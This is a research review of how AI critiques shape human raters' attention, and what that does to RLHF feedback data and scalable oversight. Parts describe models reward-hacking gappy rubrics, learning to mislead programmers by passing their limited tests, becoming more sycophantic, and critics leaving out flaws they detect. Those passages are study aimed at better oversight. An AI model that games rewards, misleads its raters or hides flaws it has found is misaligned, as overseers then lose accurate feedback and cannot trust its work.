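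This table covers the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. Its verdict was right for about 60 percent of them.

| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
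| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(The 45 percent is an estimate from the other two figures in its row.)

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict together helped them a great deal when the AI was right and hurt them about as much when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence didn't solve this problem. Raters also did significantly worse on the AI's mistakes when they saw a verdict and a confidence score without reasoning. When they saw a verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, the drop was not statistically significant, though it came close in at least one case.

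Search results and quotations were the only combination that helped raters when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong. A quotation can be accurate and useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it, and the rater still has to draw her own. In the bus example, the assistant would show her the line in report B that cites the manufacturer's brochure, without calling it a flaw.

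Search results alone and debate made so little difference that raters may have ignored them. This was a poor test of debate, because the debate version was twice as long as any other and the assistant had not been trained to argue both sides.

Neither warnings nor money prevented over-reliance. Both the instructions and the box containing the assistant's output included a warning that it made mistakes. In a separate round, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80 percent of their answers right, a much better offer than the £0.75 bonus in *Bias in the Loop*. With this bonus, unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong was 67 percent instead of 61, so they were probably trying harder. But raters who saw the reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus.

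Practice changed which help was useful. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the 280 hard sentences had risen to 74.1 percent. The quotations no longer helped, and showing the full output with confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0 percent. Help that suits beginners can therefore make the same people less accurate once they know the job.

These experiments measured over-reliance, which isn't quite the same as missing flaws the AI didn't name. When the AI wrongly calls a sentence accurate, it has overlooked a flaw, and a rater who agrees has overlooked it too. But the last column of the table also includes true sentences that the AI wrongly rejected. The form also showed raters which sentence to check, whereas a rater with a forty-page report has to decide where to look. Every kind of help made raters slower, search results most of all, but they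 may have spent the extra time reading the assistant's output.

### Asking people only when the AI is unsure

Another approach, which Jain and colleagues call hybridization, is to show people only the cases where their judgment is likely to be better than the AI's. The AI's verdict is final when its confidence is above a cutoff, and people decide the rest.

Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7 percent of the time and the majority vote of unaided raters was right 80.6 percent of the time. But on the 280 hard sentences, the raters' majority was right 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for the AI. Using the raters' majority answer for those 280 and the AI's for the rest gave about 30 more correct answers than the AI alone, raising overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

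When raters also saw the search results and quotations, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent, compared with 89.3 percent in the first round. Much of that gain may have come from practice, because these raters could have done the task before. In the later round with practiced raters, the combined system scored 90.3 percent without help and 90.5 percent with the quotations.

Hybridization spares raters from checking thousands of easy cases, but it also leaves nobody checking the AI when it is confidently wrong. The AI made roughly 236 mistakes, of which about 111 were among the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125 or so, more than half, would get through however careful the raters were. A developer could also send people a random sample of the confident cases, which would at least show how common such mistakes are.

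The method also needs a confidence score that tracks accuracy. Jain and colleagues chose the cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the method may do slightly worse on new ones. It is harder to apply to a long report, because a critic's confidence in the points it made doesn't show whether it missed one. A critic can be justifiably confident about the double-counted subsidy and the brochure and still not mention winter.

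### Judging first and seeing the critique after

The most popular remedy is to have raters examine the work alone and write down what they find before they see the critique, so that it can't guide their first search.

Radiologists have for years searched images themselves before seeing the software's marks. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, explains that US rules require this order. She tested it on people with no medical training, who searched mammograms in which cancers were rare and the software's marks were sometimes wrong or missing. People missed fewer cancers when the marks appeared after their own search than when the marks were there from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. This is good evidence for searching first, but the overall miss rate combines marked and unmarked cancers, so people may not have found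 more of the unmarked ones.

Whether people see AI advice before or after making their own judgment can also affect their verdicts. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants with advice from a supposed AI, which arrived either before or after their own judgment. Incorrect advice affected their decisions. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* (Dietz, 2026) cites these experiments as evidence that people who see the machine's assessment first usually go along with it, even when it is wrong.

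A rater who knows that a critique is coming may search less carefully. Radiologists call this the safety-net effect. In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (2019), Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues tested it with 52 people who weren't medical experts. Participants searched artificial images for clusters of tiny specks like those that can indicate breast cancer. In one condition they had no help, and in the other the software's marks appeared after their own search. An eye tracker recorded the eye movements of 48 participants.

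People searched less carefully when they knew that marks would follow, covering significantly less of each image before the marks appeared than they did without help. But they were not significantly worse at finding targets the software left unmarked, and they found more of the marked ones.

Measured against how much the effect varied from person to person, the drop in coverage was large, at about 0.8 standard deviations, but the difference for unmarked targets was only about 0.1. So the safety net seems to make people look at less of the image, but any increase in missed targets was probably small. In the experiment by Drew and colleagues, where marks were visible from the start, detection of unmarked targets fell by 25 points. The images and tasks were different, but judging first still looks much safer than seeing the marks immediately.

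It may work less well for text. A rater can't skip much of a small image, but one who expects a critique could skim thirty pages of a forty-page report. Showing critiques for only a random subset of reports, without telling raters in advance which ones, could discourage this, because raters who skimmed would sometimes have no critique to rely on. Nobody seems to have tried this.

Judging first also takes longer, because the rater does a complete review and then reads the critique. A developer who wanted critiques to speed up rating loses most of that benefit. Raters may also stick to their first answer. The teaching experts in *EduPanel* judged first and later revised only about a fifth of their scores.

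Dietz's more basic objection is that people with no support are often poor graders. She agrees that grading first removes anchoring and calls this a real improvement. But graders then have to sum up a long answer in a single number, often under a complicated rubric. They interpret the rubric differently, overlook relevant information, and may find the job so daunting that they stop trying. She makes an exception for a few highly paid professionals, such as the assessors that the US standards agency NIST hires to evaluate search systems.

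In her alternative, experts start by deciding which pieces of information a good answer needs, and a model then looks for those pieces in large numbers of answers. In the bus example, an expert might write "effect of cold weather on range", and the model would find that report B doesn't cover it. This way, experts can include questions that an AI might miss, without having to do the tedious reading themselves.

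This fits the finding in *RubricBench* that even two expert criteria helped a model judge considerably. But the list leaves out anything the expert doesn't think of, and people often discover what matters only while reading the answers. Dietz mentions this problem, and her group is working on tools that match the items already on the list to each new answer, so that experts can add to the list without rereading similar text. She presents this as a better division of labor but gives no figures on how many flaws people find with it.

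### Help on request

A critique shown only on request can't influence a rater before she asks for it. But people may not ask. In another experiment, Kunar let 20 people choose whether to see the software's marks after looking at each mammogram, and they chose to see them only 34 percent of the time.

*Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020) tested a version in which people clicked on a suspicious spot and the software showed its mark, if it had one there, with a confidence score. More than 40 people without medical expertise searched images with and without this help. They covered 66.0 percent of the image with help and 65.1 percent without, and found 65.7 percent of the targets with help and 67.3 percent without. Neither difference was significant, so asking for help didn't measurably narrow the search or improve detection.

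The software had marks for 36 of the 40 targets, but the typical person clicked on only 15 of those 36. This kind of help can only confirm or dismiss a suspicion someone already has, so a rater who never thinks of cold weather will never ask about it. Experts may ask better questions, since Du-Crow and colleagues cite clinical studies in which radiologists did improve with similar systems. Because only four targets had no mark, the experiment is weak evidence about unmarked targets.

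A second experiment added an overall score from 1 to 10 for how likely each image was to contain a target. People spent more than 10 percent longer on images that scored above 5, and moved on sooner from images that scored below 4. They also raised more false alarms on the high-scoring images. An overall grade at the top of a rating form could affect a rater's effort in the same way, even if it doesn't point out any flaws.

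*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of help at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. Ten developers each reviewed two real changes to the company's code. In one review, the AI began with a summary and a list of possible problems, while in the other it only answered the developer's questions. The researchers included the second version partly because of Tufano's finding that ready-made comments draw reviewers toward certain lines.

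Most of the developers preferred the AI to go first, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask for help only when they wanted it if they knew the code well or wanted to stay in control. One feared that with the AI's list in front of him, "maybe I could miss something else". Another guessed that a team that now misses ten problems might miss only two with such a tool. We can't tell from the study which of them was right, because the researchers interviewed the developers and didn't count the flaws they found.

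The developers' preferences make some sense in light of the DeepMind results. Someone new to the code would find few problems on her own, so a list from the AI probably helps her. Experienced reviewers would find more on their own, so a list is riskier for them, and they were also more inclined to do without one. One developer suggested a compromise in which the AI explains what the code does, he looks for problems himself, and then he asks the AI whether there are any more.

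### Remedies that still need a test

In image-search experiments where the software left some targets unmarked, researchers have tested having people judge before they see the AI's help and giving help only on request. For the other remedies, no experiment seems to have counted how many flaws people find that the AI didn't name.

**Different critiques for different raters.** In the four-person study by Wang and colleagues, everyone read the same critique, and the researchers warn that the four judgments may share its biases. Giving each rater a different critique should reduce this problem. The invented example with 20 flaws and three raters shows by how much, assuming the same chances of finding each flaw as before and ten flaws named in each critique.

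| Help for the three raters | Average flaws per rater | Pooled coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 8.0 | 15.7 |
| The same critique for all three | 10.5 | 13.8 |
| A different critique for each | 10.5 | 17.9 |
| Different critiques, but seven flaws that no critic ever names | 10.5 | 15.4 |
| The same critique for two, none for the third | 9.7 | 15.6 |

If each critique names its own random set of ten flaws, the group finds four more flaws than it would with a shared critique, without extra work for any rater. But critics tend to miss the same things. If they all miss the same seven flaws, the advantage over unaided raters disappears. Withholding the shared critique from one rater does about as well as using three different critiques that all miss those seven flaws, and it is easier to arrange.

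Giving raters different critiques makes their ratings harder to compare. If one rater prefers report A and another prefers B, the developer can't easily tell whether they have different standards or just saw different critiques. Varied critiques also don't help with a single report that has only one rater, though across thousands of reports they would stop the same types of flaw from going unmentioned every time.

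**An open field for other flaws**, such as "What did the critique miss?", takes almost no effort to add and gives raters somewhere to report a flaw like the warfarin danger. It helps less if they have stopped looking. People who worked with CriticGPT could add their own comments but seldom did. Making the field compulsory might get raters to search again, or it might just produce complaints about typos. Researchers could easily test this by giving two groups the same critique, which omits a few planted flaws, and putting the question on only one group's form.

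**People write the critique and the model revises.** *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reversed the usual roles to produce detailed video descriptions. A model drafted a description of up to 400 words, a trained annotator wrote a critique of everything that was wrong or missing, and the model revised the draft. The annotator then checked the result and changed the critique if necessary. Annotators found this faster and less tiring than writing descriptions themselves, and the descriptions were more accurate and complete.

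A person who reads a fluent draft describing a scene may still not notice what it leaves out. To guard against this, the workflow has people label easily missed details in the video, such as a slight camera shake or a change of focus, before the model writes anything. They use a checklist that professional filmmakers helped to write. People could still miss a detail that is in neither the checklist nor the draft.

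This approach also needs unusually skilled annotators. More than 600 people with experience making videos or similar content applied, and about 3 percent passed the six exams, which covered over 150 videos. Those who passed then had a month of paid training. Other experts reviewed every critique, with bonuses for annotators who made no errors and for reviewers who found some. This thoroughness mattered, because when Cen and colleagues deleted a necessary correction from each critique, models trained on the altered critiques did much worse. But with so many precautions at once, it is hard to know how much of the quality came from having people write the critiques.

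Wang and colleagues propose reviewing each paper in two separate tracks. In one, an AI writes a critique without a score, and people record where they agree, where they disagree and what important points are missing before they judge the paper. In the other, people write ordinary reviews, and an AI checks whether the evidence in each review supports its conclusions. The tracks share nothing until their results reach the person who makes the decision.

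Showing the critique to only some reviewers can help pooled coverage because the others still read the paper without it. In the invented example, four unaided reviewers would find 17.4 of the 20 flaws between them, and four reviewers with the same critique would find 14.8. Two of each would also find 17.4, with less work than four unaided reviewers if checking a critique is quicker than writing a review. If checking takes half as long, the total falls from four reviews' worth of work to three.

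The AI's checks also need checking. In the trial on one paper, ChatGPT flagged all four human reviews as superficial, inaccurate or both. When the researchers asked it to check its own critique, it found nothing wrong and gave the paper an 8, a higher score than any of the four people who had read that critique gave. This is only one case, but it supports the rule that no reviewer, human or AI, should be the only check on its own work.

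The people checking the AI's critique would also have to read the paper, which two of the four didn't do. Requiring this would preserve the independent search for problems but use up some of the time saved. Someone must then combine the findings from both tracks. The one experienced conference chair who tried this found it neither easier nor harder than usual.

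## What does narrowed attention do to the feedback data that models learn from?

When raters miss a flaw, training a model on their ratings penalizes that flaw little or not at all. If a critique leads most raters to miss the same flaws, collecting more ratings doesn't correct the mistake. Researchers have studied several steps of this process separately, but nobody appears to have traced it from the critiques that raters saw to the finished model.

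### Six to one

A simple linear model shows how the damage could arise. It is only an illustration, with chances borrowed from the invented example of 20 flaws. Suppose two flaws in the bus reports are equally bad. The critique names one, a figure from a manufacturer's brochure, and raters notice it with a chance of 0.9. It doesn't name the other, the missing winter figures, and raters notice that with a chance of 0.15. They take off one point for each flaw they notice. Averaged over many ratings, the reward model learns

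score = −0.9*a* − 0.15*b*,

where *a* is the number of named flaws and *b* the number of unnamed ones. The real harm is *a* + *b*.

The learned penalty is 0.9 for a named flaw and 0.15 for an unnamed one. A model that replaces one named flaw in its report with five unnamed ones therefore raises its score from −0.9 to −0.75. Replacing it with six would leave the score unchanged. If unaided raters noticed each flaw with probability 0.4, replacing one flaw with five would lower the score from −0.4 to −2.

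Comparisons can make the ratio larger. Suppose raters compare a report that has one flaw with a flawless one, pick the flawless one if they notice the flaw, and otherwise choose at random. They then choose correctly 95 percent of the time when the critique names the flaw and 57.5 percent when it doesn't. In the Bradley–Terry model, those rates correspond to penalties for the flaw of about 2.9 and 0.3, a ratio of almost 10 to 1.

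Further training then makes high-scoring answers more common. In the standard formula that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze, an answer's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(*βr*),

where *r* is the reward and *β* is how hard the training pushes. Say the model starts out equally likely to write the report with one named flaw and the report with five unnamed ones. At *β* = 1, it writes the five-flaw report 54 percent of the time. At *β* = 10, it does so 82 percent of the time.

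Flaws that the critique or rubric doesn't name still carry a small penalty, so the model gains nothing by adding them. It drifts toward them when avoiding a named flaw makes an unnamed one more likely. For example, if a report has a length limit, better sourcing might leave no room for the section on winter. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes this kind of drift. It gives the conditions under which endlessly pursuing a reward that covers only some of what matters makes the overall result arbitrarily bad, and shows that updating the reward over time can lead to better results.

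### Training on a rubric with gaps

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to measuring such a drift. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer medical and science questions. A second model checked each answer against an automatically generated rubric, and the reward depended on how many criteria the answer met. Three frontier models then compared answers from before and after training.

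In the medical run with the more accurate checker, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions. Without the rubric, the judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent to being correct or leaving something out. As training went on, answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. They claim only a correlation between the rubrics' weights and the decline.

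Overall quality fell less when the checker was more accurate. It fell by 2.3 points in medicine and 1.7 in science with a weaker checker, but by about 1 point in medicine and 0.3 in science with the stronger one. Even a perfect checker can't penalize a flaw that no criterion mentions. The same pattern appeared with HealthBench, a set of rubrics written by physicians, so rubrics written by people have this weakness too.

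This experiment shows how a gap in the criteria can carry over to a trained model. Because every judge was a model, it does not show how a critique leads a person to overlook something.

### Why more raters don't fix a shared mistake

More ratings reduce random error. They would let a developer measure the 0.15 more precisely, but they wouldn't raise it to 0.9.

Shapira and colleagues prove a version of this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They assume unlimited data, so random errors average out. If raters on balance favor answers that agree with the user, the reward model scores those answers higher on balance, and even mild training with that reward model makes the language model more sycophantic. The training result applies to any undesirable trait that is more common among high-scoring answers, which could include a flaw that raters overlook.

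They also tested the prediction. For questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they generated several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others.

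The way a developer combines several ratings also matters. In the invented example, with three raters who miss flaws independently:

| Rule for counting a flaw | Named flaw counts | Unnamed flaw counts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater reports it | 90% | 15% | 6 to 1 |
| At least two of three report it | 97% | 6% | 16 to 1 |
| Any of the three reports it | 99.9% | 39% | 2.6 to 1 |

Requiring a majority of raters to report a flaw makes the imbalance worse, because it discards flaws that only one rater noticed. Counting every report helps, but it also lets in any invented flaw that a single rater believes. And it works only if raters miss different things, because a flaw that the critique leads all of them to overlook is never reported.

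### When agreement stops meaning quality

Developers sometimes choose raters who tend to agree with each other. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI selected annotators for GPT-3 who agreed with each other at a high rate, 76 percent.

A shared critique can raise agreement between raters while hiding flaws from them. In the invented example, two unaided raters agree about whether a given flaw is present 52 percent of the time. With the critique, they agree 82 percent of the time about named flaws and 75 percent of the time about unnamed ones. Agreement about unnamed flaws rises because both raters usually miss them. A team that tracked only agreement would think the ratings of unnamed flaws had improved when they had gotten worse. If it also dismissed raters who often disagreed with their colleagues, it might lose someone who notices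 flaws the critique leaves out.

In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, annotators read a list of key features of a good answer before comparing two answers. Claude 3 Opus had written some of the features, and each annotator picked the five that seemed most important. The annotators agreed 70 percent of the time on helpfulness and 86 percent on harmlessness. Since they all saw such a list, we can't tell from these figures how much of the agreement came from the list.

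### When the critic and the model share blind spots

The critic often comes from the same family as the model being trained, and may be the same model. If the two overlook the same things, the critique will tend to omit the flaws that the model being trained is most likely to produce, and raters who rely on the critique won't penalize those flaws.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Their measure has the form

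*κ* = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*),

where *o* is how often two models agree and *e* is how often they would agree if they had the same accuracy but their mistakes were unrelated. It is zero for unrelated mistakes and rises toward 1 as the mistakes become more alike. Two models that give different wrong answers count as disagreeing.

Researchers had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be correct, and 67 percent of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, with 51 percent correct compared with the smaller Qwen model's 41 percent.

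Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more of their errors in this study.

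Newer models haven't escaped the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56. For *n* judges with an average correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

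*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

which comes to 1.4 for these three. Using different companies' models didn't make the judges more independent. On the same questions, the errors of three Gemini models had a lower correlation, 0.42. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models on a language-reasoning task were worth about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, though independent judges of that quality would almost never be wrong together.

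Some of this overlap may come from errors in the answer keys. If a reference answer is wrong, every good judge will appear to make the same mistake. When Hossain and colleagues randomly altered up to 10 percent of the reference answers, the correlation among ten weaker judges barely changed. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, and a faulty key would matter more for judges that are wrong only 8 percent of the time.

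These studies also used questions with set answers instead of written critiques, so they don't measure how often a critic misses the winter figures because the writer did. A model can find flaws in its own work, as Saunders and colleagues showed with summaries. Still, using a critic from another company seems like weak protection against such shared misses.

A less capable critic may sometimes add more than a stronger one because it makes different errors. In Hossain's data, the errors of frontier models and small open models were barely correlated (0.07). Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models raised its effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right slightly less often than that of a panel of just GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok. Weaker models may therefore be more useful for suggesting flaws to check than for voting.

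People seem to make more varied mistakes than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Human raters are valuable partly because of that variety, but a shared critique can reduce it. Berzak and colleagues found that when people corrected one parser's output, the corrected version also favored the other parser, so tendencies that models share can survive human review.

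### Programs that passed the raters' tests

An early experiment showed how a model might learn what raters check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave programmers ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The programmers typically wrote two or three simple tests. To imitate this limited checking, the researchers trained a model with a reward for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

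After the model was trained, the programmers approved 14 percentage points more of its programs, but the programs were hardly more correct. The programmers accepted 48 percent of the wrong programs, up from 30 percent. The trained model made fewer of the errors that they looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list, and its wrong programs were harder to read. Nobody saw a critique in this experiment, but the programmers' usual checks directed their attention much as flaws named in a critique would.

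In the experiment's reading task, approval again rose without a matching gain in accuracy. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut most stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answers, and that the reward model didn't see the story at all. When they fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent in the one setting they reran.

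Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human ratings or rerun the programming task. That task had problems too. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which could itself have encouraged dense code. They accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people. Wen's experiment is a useful example of how this could happen, but it doesn't reliably measure the size of the effect.

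### What a critic learns from approval

Developers also train critics on human ratings. For CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues told raters to favor critiques that were accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of petty complaints. Even with these sensible instructions, raters can only credit points they can confirm.

Suppose a critic earns one point when the rater accepts a comment and loses one when she rejects it. She accepts an obvious comment about the brochure 95 percent of the time, so it earns 0.9 points on average. Another comment, that report A underestimates future electricity prices, is correct but would take an hour to check. She accepts it half the time, so it earns nothing on average, and even a slight penalty for length would teach the critic to leave it out. The critic would then name flaws that raters could have found alone and omit those they need help with. A critic may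 already fail to state some of the flaws it detects, and this kind of reward could make it omit more of them.

Planted flaws can counteract this, because the developer knows they are real even if the rater doubts them. McAleese and colleagues had raters give a separate score for whether a critique included the known bug.

Another option is to reward a critique for its effect on the answer. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes three rewards for critics. The first scores the critique itself for qualities such as being specific and constructive. The second compares only the revised answer with the original, giving 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if it is about the same and 0 if it is worse. The third scores the critique and revision together. Under the second reward, a critique that sounds good but changes nothing earns only 0.5. But if the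 judge doesn't notice the missing winter figures, a critique that gets them added also earns no more than 0.5.

### Could ratings made with critiques still train better models?

Critiques could make the feedback more balanced, because unaided raters also overlook flaws. In one version of the earlier example, unaided raters noticed 60 percent of easy flaws and 20 percent of hard ones, which made the average penalty for an easy flaw three times that for a hard one. Suppose a critic names the hard flaws, and raters then notice 90 percent of those but only 50 percent of the easy ones. The imbalance shrinks, with the average penalty for a hard flaw now 1.8 times that for an easy one, and raters notice 70 percent of flaws on average instead of 40. A critic that covers nearly every serious flaw leaves the model few harmful shortcuts, even if raters find nothing on their own.

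Researchers could settle this by having raters judge the same answers with and without critiques, training one model on each set of ratings, and comparing the flaws in the two models' answers. No published study appears to have done so. The closest studies replace most or all human ratings with a model's.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared two chat assistants, one trained with a reward model based on human labels and the other with a reward model based on labels that a model generated without supervision. They did equally well on average, but the assistant based on human labels was better at math and code, while the other was better at chat and safety. *RLTHF* (2025) combined a model's labels with human corrections for 6 or 7 percent of the data, and the resulting model beat one trained entirely on human labels.

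Both results suggest that human ratings are far from perfect and that model help could improve them. But other AI models scored the assistants in both studies, and they might have missed the same flaws as the models that produced the labels. The scores therefore can't show whether the assistants got worse in ways that the models don't detect.

The video-description study by Cen and colleagues offers some evidence for the opposite worry, because models trained on critiques that lacked a correction did much worse. But the researchers removed the corrections directly and didn't test whether seeing a model's critique makes people omit them.

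### Checks on the data

A team that collects ratings with critiques can have people rate a random sample of the answers without critiques. If a critique cuts the chance of noticing a flaw from 0.4 to 0.15, about 50 answers with that flaw in each group would usually be enough to detect the drop. If the flaw occurs in one answer in 20, the team would need about 1,000 unaided ratings. It would be best if some of the unaided raters had never worked with the critic, because the others may have picked up its habits.

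Combining the existing ratings more cleverly is unlikely to replace this sample. In Kohli's experiment, established methods recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues also recommend a small set of trusted examples to reveal mistakes that judges share. They warn against treating each vote as separate evidence. If ten raters judge 100 answers, the team has at most 100 independent observations, not 1,000. In one test, counting each vote separately made one set of answers look significantly better in 28 percent of samples where a proper analysis found no significant difference.

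Planted flaws are most useful when they are ones the critic usually misses. To find them, the team can run the critic several times on flawed answers and keep the flaws it misses. The team can also collect flaws from user complaints, experts and models of a different kind. It needs to update the selection regularly because both the critic and the trained model change.

The same flaws can be used to test the reward model directly. The team makes two copies of a good answer, then adds a flaw the critic usually catches to the first copy and an equally serious flaw it usually misses to the second. They then compare how far the reward model's score falls for each copy. Repeating this with a few hundred answers would replace the invented 6 to 1 with a measured ratio, without any new ratings.

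Finally, the team needs to record the text of the critique each rater saw, which version of the critic wrote it, and whether the rater saw it before or after judging the answer. The record should also show which flaws the rater copied from the critique and which she added herself. If the team later discovers that one version of the critic never mentioned missing data, it can find the ratings made with that version and have new raters judge those answers without seeing the critiques.
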